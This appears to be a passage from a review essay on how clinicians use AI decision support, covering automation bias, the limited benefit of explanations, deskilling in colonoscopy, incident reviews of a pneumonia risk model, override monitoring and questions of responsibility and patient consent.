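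Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand instead of generating them from a model, so flaws in explanation software cannot account for the result.

A smaller study suggests that explanations can make clinicians doubt wrong advice without leading them to reject it. In a preprint, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The geneticists answered once without help and again after seeing the AI's prediction, which was wrong for six of the photographs. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw heat maps and scores for how much the eyes,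 nose and mouth had contributed to the prediction.

When the prediction was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points without explanations and 20 points with them. Their confidence also fell, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale without explanations and 0.15 points with them. The researchers did not report a statistical test of this difference, and the groups were small. If the difference is real, it could still matter in a hospital, where a doctor with doubts can ask a colleague or order another test, which the geneticists in the experiment could not do.

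The kind of explanation may also matter. Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared explanations that pointed to features of the patient's X-ray with ones that showed a typical example of the disease. According to Kraft and colleagues, radiologists given the first kind were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, mostly without being aware of the effect. Greater receptiveness improves accuracy when the advice is right, but it makes clinicians safer only if they do not become equally receptive to wrong advice.

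### What the positive studies measured

These results seem to conflict with the review by Ud Din and colleagues, in which 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement. Six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. But only eight of the review's 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and in some of the positive studies, the improvements credited to explanations came mainly from the AI's predictions.

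In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map. The review counts this as a positive result for explanations, but 5.2 points of the 6.0-point gain came from the prediction, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% changed for the worse. They always saw the heat map last, so some of the 0.8-point gain could have come from looking at the scan a third time.

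Only six studies in the review were designed to measure whether explanations made clinicians safer, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the output harder to understand and lowered their accuracy compared with the simplest version, but did not change how much they trusted the system.

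### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give several paragraphs of reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial that tested the effect of such advice on 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others.

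The course did not prevent the harm but may have reduced it. The trial had no group of untrained physicians for comparison. It also did not compare wrong suggestions with and without reasons, so its results do not show how much the reasons contributed to the harm.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied errors the AI made on its own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen set, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

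The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors could not see its suggestions, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without prompting. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them in 38.8% of consultations without visible advice and 55.8% of those with it. Showing the suggestions can therefore account for at most about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers might have attributed the whole 55.8% to automation bias.

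The doctors therefore seem to have gained more from the assistant than they lost. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors had no other reference tools, and the researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues describe the study as a stress test, not an estimate of the assistant's benefit in ordinary clinics.

### Why clinicians miss the mistakes

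One likely reason is anchoring, in which a person starts from the first answer she sees and adjusts it too little. Suppose the emergency physician would have put the risk for the man with the chest infection at 10%. If she sees 30% on the screen first, she might look at his steady blood pressure, lower the figure to 22% and feel that she has accounted for her own findings. An explanation can strengthen this effect by giving her reasons for 30% and none for a lower figure.

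Clinicians can also mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and measured their accuracy and confidence. Participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

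Clinicians may not notice when this happens to them. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, the doctors often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. Clinicians do worry about the effect on others. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees warned of AI systems presenting wrong conclusions with confidence. One surgeon said a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer.

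Checking also takes time. If a system is wrong in one case in 20 and a proper check takes three minutes, a doctor who checks every case spends an hour for each error the system makes. If she catches only 40% of the errors, that rises to two and a half hours for each error caught. A doctor with a full waiting room may reasonably decide to check less, and after a long run of correct advice she may stop checking. The experiments above did not vary how much time clinicians had, so they do not show how much worse automation bias becomes under time pressure.

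### Whether the user can verify the answer

Some researchers have proposed that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer, and so recognise a wrong one. On this view, it need not describe how the model works. If a program marks a thin line on an X-ray as a fracture, the radiologist can check the answer by looking at the line. But she may have to work through the whole case again to check a language model's diagnosis that depends on a dozen findings.

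Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference in the effort of checking could explain why AI has helped clinicians more with mammograms and colonoscopies than with open-ended diagnosis. The idea fits those results, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

Cohen and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam. Each person answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 20, and each group saw different information.

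| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Persuasion alone could not have done both. With visual puzzles, however, people who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers, while those who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups in that experiment were not statistically significant.

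The proposal could explain the contrast. Someone answering a logic question has all the relevant facts on the page and can check each step against them, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. But participants could also check the experts' explanations of the logic questions, and those helped much less. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. Being able to verify an answer therefore does not ensure that people do it, or do it well.

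The experiment with the biased pneumonia model supports the proposal in a different way. The highlighted bones gave clinicians a reason to distrust the model but did not help them decide whether the patient had pneumonia. Such an explanation could be useful without verifying anything, because a clinician who distrusted the prediction could ignore it and return to her own judgement, but clinicians seldom used it that way.

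The emergency physician can check the inputs behind the 30% estimate, though not the estimate itself. If the screen lists a heart rate of 180 and the bedside monitor shows 80, she knows within seconds that the estimate is unreliable. For predictions of future events, a short list of inputs with their times might therefore be more useful than an account of how the model weighed them.

Afroogh and colleagues also want verification to replace explanations added afterwards, but they mean something broader by it. Qualified experts would follow agreed procedures to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, so that users could rely on the system without knowing how it works. This would protect patients from a system that performs badly in general, but it would not help a clinician decide whether a particular output is wrong.

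### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians can also harm patients by rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases, and clinicians accept 75% of its right advice and correct 60% of its wrong advice. Their joint accuracy is 73.5%, well below the 90% they would reach by accepting everything. If explanations raised acceptance of right advice to 90% and lowered correction of wrong advice to 40%, joint accuracy would rise to 85%. Uncorrected errors would increase from 4% to 6% of cases, but rejections of right advice would fall from 22.5% to 9%. Most hospitals would favor that change unless the uncorrected errors were much more dangerous than the rejections.

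Something like this may have happened in a randomised trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians, which Sánchez reviews. The physicians worked through difficult written cases, and blinded experts scored their diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

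Emergency physicians also ignored a system in real use. Ud Din and colleagues describe a hospital that gave 45 of them AI predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps as they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. How much this mattered depends on how often they had been wrong to begin with, since an accurate model adds little if the physician has already reached the same conclusion.

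Hospitals have a legitimate reason for using persuasive explanations to counter under-reliance, provided they have tested the system on their own patients and measured how often staff reject its correct advice. But an explanation is a crude remedy if it is just as persuasive when the system is wrong. A hospital could instead show staff the system's test results, including cases where it was right and they were wrong.

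### Alternatives to explaining the output

A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the system's answer. This prevents that answer from becoming their starting point, and gives the hospital a record of how often the advice changed a decision for better or worse. Wrong advice can still mislead clinicians who do this. In the study by Sümer and colleagues, all the geneticists committed to an answer first, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

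Answering before seeing the AI's answer may mainly protect people who are already confident. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer in the visual puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence cut their odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. This protects confident clinicians when they are right but makes it harder for the system to help them when they are wrong.

Kraft and colleagues tested the timing of AI help with eight professionals who mark brief arousals in overnight sleep recordings. The AI helped either from the start or as a check after the professional had finished. In some sessions it showed only its output, and in others it also showed explanations, its confidence and the threshold it used. When the AI served as a check, participants performed about 30% better at finding individual arousals with this added information than with the output alone. This combination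 also took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. The researchers scored the results against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so participants who agreed with the AI more could score higher for that reason alone.

Cognitive forcing goes further by making users stop and think before accepting advice, for example by requiring them to give a reason. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people often followed an AI's suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface included such a step. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two studies that found a safety benefit used similar ideas. One showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them trust the system more appropriately.

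These designs should be tested in larger trials, because a gain of 2.1 points among 16 readers is weak evidence. They also slow clinicians down in every case, including the great majority in which the system is right. A hospital could reduce the delay by adding the extra step only when the clinician and the system disagree. But this would miss errors they both make, and in the simulated consultations doctors made more than a third of the AI's mistakes even without seeing its advice.

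An easier option is to show the system's uncertainty. Thomas Dratsch recommends displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The evidence for displaying probabilities is mixed. In the logic experiment, people who saw them corrected somewhat more wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer, but accepted fewer right ones, so their joint accuracy was slightly lower. The review by Strong and colleagues found that some formats add mental effort or encourage over-reliance, but it also found benefits in 38 of its 53 studies of explanations or uncertainty displays.

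A probability also helps only if it falls when the system is wrong, whereas a warning about a known failure mode does not depend on the system's confidence. In the hip-fracture audit, the network made ten errors on 400 X-rays, three of them on the six that showed abnormal bones. A radiologist rechecking those six would review two X-rays for each error present, compared with about 56 among the other 394. Six X-rays are too few to make the exact ratio reliable, but a specific warning can direct her limited time to the cases where checking is most likely to find an error.

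The warning has to describe something the clinician can see, such as a deformed hip or a patient's age. General advice that AI makes mistakes gives her no reason to check one case more carefully than another, which may be one reason the 20-hour course on AI did not prevent harm when physicians received bad suggestions. Researchers could test a specific warning by telling some clinicians that the biased pneumonia model overestimates the risk in patients aged 80 or over, showing others only the heat map, and comparing how often each group corrects the model's mistakes.

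## How clinicians and hospitals learn from mistakes

Clinicians and hospitals can learn three things from mistakes. Clinicians can get better at the task itself, such as telling one kind of skin lesion from another. They can also learn when the system is unreliable. Hospitals can learn to correct the system or change how staff use it. But a hospital can warn its doctors about a pattern of errors, such as a model overestimating pneumonia in patients over 80, only after someone has noticed it.

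Each kind of learning needs different information. To get better at diagnosis, a clinician needs to find out what her patients actually had, and it helps if someone can point to the sign she missed. To learn when a system is unreliable, she needs to compare its advice with the true outcome in many cases, because a single error could be bad luck. To fix an error, a hospital needs to know its cause to choose the repair, and needs a record of similar errors to judge whether the repair is worth making.

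### Teaching students what a network noticed

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) used a finding from heat maps to teach medical students. Their network sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, including pigmented actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer and that people often misclassify. The researchers made Grad-CAM heat maps for all the training images and measured how strongly each map highlighted the surrounding skin relative to the lesion. This ratio averaged 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it predicted anything else.

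This made medical sense. Ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them always shows sun damage, while the skin around other lesions may not. The researchers suspected that people miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion. They gave 189 fourth-year students with no experience of detecting skin cancer a 30-minute lecture and then 25 images to diagnose. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around actinic keratoses, and they took the test again.

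Students correctly diagnosed 47.3% of actinic keratoses, up from 32.5%, and 59.1% of all lesions, up from 55.2%. Actinic keratoses appeared in six of the 25 images and accounted for nearly all of the overall gain. On the other 19 images, accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, so the students did not get worse at diagnosing other lesions.

The paper describes no comparison group that repeated the test without hearing the clue. Practice alone could explain some of the gain, but it would probably have improved scores on the other lesions too. The students took the second test immediately, so the result does not show whether they would remember the clue a month later. Actinic keratoses made up 24% of the test but only 3% of the 1,412 images in the researchers' larger experiments. Where they are that rare, a student who sees sun damage everywhere could make many more false diagnoses.

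The heat maps alone would not have justified the lesson. A network misled by surgical ink might also respond to the skin around a lesion, and it would be wrong to teach students that ink indicates melanoma. The researchers could distinguish a real clue from a misleading one because they already knew what causes actinic keratoses. Since the clue is a fact about skin, it remains useful even if the heat maps described the network badly, and students can use it without the software.

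### Losing a skill

Using AI can also make clinicians worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who regularly used software that points out possible bowel growths. They measured how often these doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, without the software. The study covered four Polish centres, and every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

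Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6.0-point fall, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI could still have caused the fall, because the study was observational and compared two periods. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier patients. Age and sex do not seem to explain the result. The odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.73 times their earlier level based on the raw figures, and to 0.69 times in an analysis that included both factors. But doctors may have chosen which patients to examine without AI for reasons that the researchers did not record.

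Workload may also explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). A hurried doctor may find fewer adenomas whether or not she has been using AI. The researchers were struck that detection fell most in centres that had started with the highest rates. This could partly be chance, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will tend to have a lower rate in the next.

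Even if AI caused the whole fall in the detection rate, the doctors may still have known how to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for a prompt. A reminder might correct that, whereas a lost skill would need practice. The detection rate would fall in either case, so it doesn't show which one happened.

A hospital would also need to weigh the fall against the benefit of the software. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a hospital had the smaller gain and the Polish loss, it would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 40% of colonoscopies. With the larger gain, the threshold would be about 30%. This is only a rough guide, because the extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured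 how many people later developed cancer.

Work published in 2026 has added little new data on lost skill. Sánchez's review relies on the Polish study alone for evidence of it, and concludes that that study does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Sánchez chose studies selectively, so other relevant ones may exist. *From model failure to system harm* also lists deskilling among the long-term effects that researchers have barely quantified.

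### Never gaining a skill, or learning the system's mistakes

The Polish doctors had learned to perform colonoscopies before they used AI, but a trainee who has always used it may never gain the skill. To find out, researchers would have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided. Testing the same trainees before and after they used AI would not work, because beginners start without the skill.

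Beginners may be more at risk because they defer to the AI more than experts do. In the skin lesion experiments, the least experienced participants changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's probabilities in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts. The beginners tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident in it. This often helped them, because the AI was usually right, but it does not show that they could make the correct diagnosis alone the next time.

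A trainee might also learn the system's mistakes. Suppose a program often misses growth-plate fractures in children, and a junior doctor reads hundreds of X-rays with it. If nobody tells her which children had fractures, she may start to mistake these fractures for normal gaps in the bone. She would then miss them even without the program, so the hospital could not solve the problem by switching it off.

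The Spanish study of simulated consultations measured how often doctors made the AI's mistakes without seeing its advice. A hospital could run a similar test and repeat it after a year of using a system. If doctors' unaided mistakes had come to resemble the system's more closely, they might be learning its errors.

### Learning when to distrust the system

Experienced clinicians do not always notice when a system is wrong. Tschandl and colleagues altered their network's probabilities for some images so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The altered output misled experts as well as less experienced participants, and across all 155 participants a median gain of 9.5 percentage points with the unaltered AI became a median loss of 6.3 points.

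When experts answered faster than their own average, which the researchers took as a sign of confidence, they gained nothing from the unaltered AI, but they gained about 13 points when they answered slowly. Tschandl and colleagues therefore suggest that experts should ignore the AI when they are confident, a rule that might have helped the experts in the study. People can follow this rule without knowing how the system works, but it helps only those whose confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

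To learn a more specific rule, such as one about deformed hips, clinicians need feedback on the system's past advice. The emergency physician will often get none. If she sends a patient home and he goes to another hospital, she may never hear about it. If she moves him to a bed with closer monitoring and he stays well, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the monitoring may have kept him from deteriorating.

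Feedback on individual cases also accumulates slowly. Suppose the system gives a 30% risk to patients who have already responded to oxygen, but only 16% of them deteriorate. The physician would need to follow about 75 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she sees one a week, that would take nearly a year and a half. A department of 20 physicians seeing patients at the same rate could collect that many cases in about a month if it recorded the estimates and outcomes in one place.

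A shared record also keeps one memorable case from having too much influence. A physician who has seen the system miss a patient who died may distrust the next low score. If she also knows how many patients with low scores stayed well, she can judge whether that death justifies changing her practice.

The experiments with clinicians described so far provide little evidence of how well feedback works. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI got no feedback from patients' later care, and those who came to accept more of a tool's blood-clot findings may simply have stopped checking them. By contrast, *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. A change in acceptance is evidence of learning only if clinicians accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

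In a useful experiment, one group of clinicians would learn the true outcome after each case, another would get a short description of the system's weaknesses, and a third would get neither. Weeks later, all three would work through new cases in which some of the system's advice was right and some was wrong. The researchers could also update the system halfway through, because a clinician who has learned the weaknesses of one version may be wrong about the next.

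### One error in an incident review

Suppose a 74-year-old woman with pneumonia arrives in the emergency department. The system estimates her risk of deterioration at 10%, below the hospital's alert level of 20%, and the physician sends her to a general ward. Nine hours later, staff find her in respiratory failure. The hospital reviews the incident to establish what went wrong and whether it could happen again.

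If the system is an additive model, the reviewers can print the calculation. These invented figures are in log-odds.

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.2 |
| Age 74 | +0.2 |
| Fast breathing | +0.5 |
| Chronic lung disease | −0.7 |
| Lactate (none available) | 0 |
| Total | −2.2, a risk of 10% |

The table suggests two problems. The woman's lactate was high, but the laboratory reported it ten minutes after the system made its estimate. Lactate would have contributed +0.9, raising her estimated risk to 21%, just enough for an alert. The model also lowered its estimate because she had lung disease, much as the 1990s pneumonia models did for patients with asthma. If the model had left out lung disease, its estimate would have been 18% without the lactate result and 35% with it.

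The reviewers now know that every patient with chronic lung disease gets the same reduction, so they can list the other patients with the disease and reconsider their cases. They can also ask whoever maintains the model to remove the term, although someone would have to check how this affected the other estimates.

If the system is a vendor's secret boosted-tree model, the reviewers have only the 10% figure. A log that lists every input with its time can still reveal the first problem, the missing lactate result, and the reviewers can then arrange for the system to recalculate when a late result arrives. They can do this without seeing inside the model, and they would need the log even if the model were readable, because they have to know which values it received.

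To investigate the lung disease, the reviewers can ask the vendor to rerun the case without that diagnosis. If the estimated risk rises from 10% to 16%, the diagnosis lowered this woman's estimate, but the reviewers cannot tell whether it does so for everyone. The result might also understate the effect, because the model's estimate may still reflect the lung disease if her inhalers are on the medication list.

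The vendor must rerun the version used at the time of the incident. If a newer version gives 22%, the update may have fixed the fault, or it may have raised this patient's estimate for an unrelated reason. Balendran and colleagues recommend that a report also cover the order of events, the working environment and any other systems that affected the output. Here, the report should include the slow laboratory.

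The reviewers can then compare similar cases. Suppose 60 other patients with pneumonia and chronic lung disease had an average estimated risk of 9%. The hospital would have expected five or six to deteriorate, but 11 did. If the estimates were right, the chance of seeing 11 or more would be about 2%. The reviewers looked at this group because of the incident, so they should check the next 60 such patients before concluding that the model is wrong. Meanwhile, the hospital can warn staff that the estimate may be too low for these patients.

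This comparison could miss a fault like the asthma pattern, because low estimates for people with lung disease would look accurate if those patients were already getting extra care. To find the fault in an opaque model, reviewers would have to suspect lung disease themselves and test it by changing that input.

Reviewers cannot determine from either kind of model whether the low estimate caused the harm. The physician might have chosen the general ward anyway, or no monitored bed might have been free. To judge this, the reviewers need her notes and her account of the decision, including whether she looked at the screen. Balendran and colleagues suggest borrowing from drug safety, where investigators grade the link between a drug and a suspected harm on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely". Reviewers might reasonably grade the link in this case as "possible".

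### What incident reports can count

Many hospitals will never see enough similar errors to find a pattern on their own, so regulators collect reports from all of them. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm, 9% disruption to care, and 4% near misses, in which someone stepped in before the problem caused harm.

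Most of the problems had little to do with the algorithm's reasoning. In 82% of the reports, the main cause was a failure to get good data into the device, and many of these involved mechanical faults in one model of mammography machine. Errors in the algorithm accounted for about 9%. Only 7% of the reports were mainly about how people used the device, but 56% of those described harm, compared with 13% of the others. For example, some people having heart attacks consulted a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so its output may have been correct.

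Manufacturers have to report certain malfunctions even if nobody is hurt, but a clinician who misreads a screen without consequences may tell no one. The reports could therefore leave out most harmless mistakes in use, so the difference between 56% and 13% does not prove that misuse is four times as dangerous as a faulty device.

For similar reasons, a hospital cannot calculate an error rate from reports alone. It needs to know how many times staff used the system and how many errors the system made, including those nobody noticed. Suppose one hospital reports 12 errors in 40,000 scans over a year and another reports 3 in 2,000. The first has the lower reporting rate, at 0.3 per 1,000 scans against 1.5. But the second hospital's rate may be higher only because its staff checked more carefully for errors.

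National figures have the same problem. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for the 691 AI devices they studied, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All the reports concerned 36 devices. The other 655 may have been safe, hardly used or poorly monitored. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 reports to AI devices, but the vast majority involved two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with an app. A hospital choosing an image reader can learn very little from that total.

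Reviewing every case in a defined group can show how often advice is harmful and whether it also prevents harm, which incident reports alone cannot. *From model failure to system harm* describes such a review in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 consultations, the advice fully addressed an existing risk. A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the AI, though these results do not make the harmful recommendations acceptable.

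### Override records and monitoring

The Kenyan reviewers could see how much harmful advice had reached the notes. Hospitals could collect similar information continuously by recording when clinicians override a system, but none of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported overrides. Only two had planned in advance to measure safety outcomes, and they relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects and standard questionnaires. One study routinely compared its algorithm's decisions with clinicians' decisions as a quality check, so such data can exist even when they aren't published.

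An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts. The same review cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts, and in some cases more than 73%. Those clinicians may have been tired of alerts, or the alerts may have been poor. Suppose doctors override 600 of 1,000 warnings of deterioration. If 12 of those 600 patients deteriorate, most of the overrides were reasonable, and the hospital might raise the risk level that triggers an alert. If 150 deteriorate, doctors are dismissing warnings they need. To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to link each override to the patient's outcome, and it helps if doctors record their reasons.

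The hospital should also examine the advice that clinicians accepted, because errors caused by automation bias leave no override to investigate. Each month, it could have a clinician who has not seen the system's output review a random sample of accepted cases. Once or twice a year, it could also have staff read a set of past cases without AI. Their scores would show whether unaided skill was falling, without withholding the software from any current patient.

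Regular monitoring matters because a system can get worse without an obvious failure. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the American veterans' health service whose warnings became less reliable over time, with more false positives. It recommends that hospitals decide in advance which results would trigger a response, and who would be responsible for restricting the system, returning to an earlier version or withdrawing it. It also recommends comparing the number of harms and near misses with the number of times staff used the system. The paper says these safeguards still need testing, since there is little evidence so far that this kind of governance reduces harm to patients.

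## Responsibility, consent and what the law requires clinicians to be shown

Some philosophers and doctors would object to clinicians acting on an opaque system's advice even if a hospital had tested the system, monitored it closely and found that patients did better with it. They argue that a clinician must be able to justify her decisions, that patients are entitled to reasons before they agree to treatment, and that a clinician has no sensible way to respond when an opaque system's advice conflicts with her own judgment. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* concludes that decision support without explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. Legislators share some of these concerns and have made rules about what developers must disclose.

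### Answering for a decision

The builders of MYCIN wanted it to explain its advice because physicians are responsible for what they do. Some still argue that clinicians must be able to answer for their decisions by giving reasons, and that they cannot do this when they act on advice from a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

Few people dispute that clinicians are responsible. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, found that most of the authors it covered expect physicians to remain responsible even if AI takes over many of their tasks. The argument is weaker where it equates the reasons for a decision with the reasons behind the system's output. Suppose the emergency physician gives the last monitored bed to the man with the chest infection, and a colleague asks why. She can reply that the system put his risk at 30%, that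 about 30 in 100 patients with that score deteriorate at this hospital, and that the other patient had a much lower score. Her colleague can check each of these claims. She would defend her use of a potassium result in much the same way, because she knows that the laboratory checks its equipment, even if she could not describe how the equipment works.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) links accountability to a clinician's ability to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment. The emergency physician can do that here, but only because her hospital has checked the system's calibration. Without that check, she could say only that the number was on the screen. She would also struggle to tell her colleague whether the 30% allowed for the oxygen the man had already received, unless the system listed its inputs with their times.

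Responsibility can also push clinicians towards accepting bad advice. A physician who follows the system and is wrong can point to its good record, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she has to explain why she ignored a warning. She may therefore defer to the system to protect herself, even when she has good evidence against it. A hospital can reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason with each override and judging the decision by what the physician knew at the time.

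### What a patient needs to know

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch imagine a system that predicts an aggressive breast cancer better than any doctor. It estimates that a patient, Mary, has a 92% risk. They argue that her doctor ought to rely on the system, just as a general practitioner relies on a specialist to interpret a scan. But Mary can make an informed choice only if she understands how the facts about her lead to the prediction. If nobody can explain the 92%, her doctor cannot both follow the system and give her the explanation she needs. Bjerring and Busch accept that the doctor can still look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with Mary's values.

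One reply is that doctors already use tests and drugs they cannot explain. Bjerring and Busch answer that when a doctor does not understand a blood test, some specialist usually does, and that when nobody understands a drug, the doctor at least knows who took part in the trials and how well it worked. But a doctor can know the same things about a well-tested opaque system, as radiologists do about the breast screening software in the MASAI trial. Bjerring and Busch also worry that a network might combine facts such as coffee consumption, hair colour and distance to work in a way that would make no sense to anyone, even if the developers listed them. That could happen, but they acknowledge that their examples are extreme and that many medical systems will be less opaque.

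Bjerring and Busch also assume in their argument that future systems will be more accurate and better informed than the doctor. Today's doctors often know something relevant that the system does not, which gives them a reason to depart from its advice.

Mary may not need the network's reasons for every choice. To decide whether to have extra scans, she needs to know how often women with her score develop the cancer, what the scans can detect and what harm they might do. Reasons matter more when she can correct them. Suppose she prefers hormone treatment, but the system ranks it low because her record lists a blood clot that she never had. If she sees only the ranking, she may give up the treatment without learning of a mistake she could have corrected.

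Patients and clinicians may need different information. A clinician needs to know the operating point and the known failure modes, while a patient may mainly want to know that software influenced the advice, how often it is wrong for people like her and what else she could choose. Bjerring and Busch note that patients also differ in how much they want to take part in decisions. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation, together with other measures, can provide the kind of explainability that patients and physicians need to make their own decisions.

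### When the clinician and the system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Thomas Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens (2020), in which a dermatologist diagnoses one skin disease and an AI system, with similar confidence, diagnoses another. If a colleague disagreed with her, they could compare reasons, and one might notice something the other had missed. She cannot compare reasons with an opaque system. *The Deception of Certainty* relates her position to what philosophers call the novice/two-expert problem, in which someone must choose between experts without being able to judge their arguments. Grote and Berens think it would seem reasonable for her to defer, since the system has probably learned from several experts, but they doubt that she can properly assess its reliability.

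Pozzi and colleagues consider three policies: always defer to the system, let the clinician overrule it, or ask another doctor. They test these on an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor prefers to withhold them and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question.

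The doctor may disregard what the patient has told her if she simply defers to the system, but overruling it would mean losing whatever it has learned from similar patients. Consulting a second doctor would take time and might produce yet another suggested treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would have her treat the system's output as one piece of evidence. That evidence might lead her to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

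This is sensible advice, but a compromise between two recommendations is not necessarily safer. A short course could cause bleeding in a patient who needed no drug. The doctor still has to decide how much weight to give the system.

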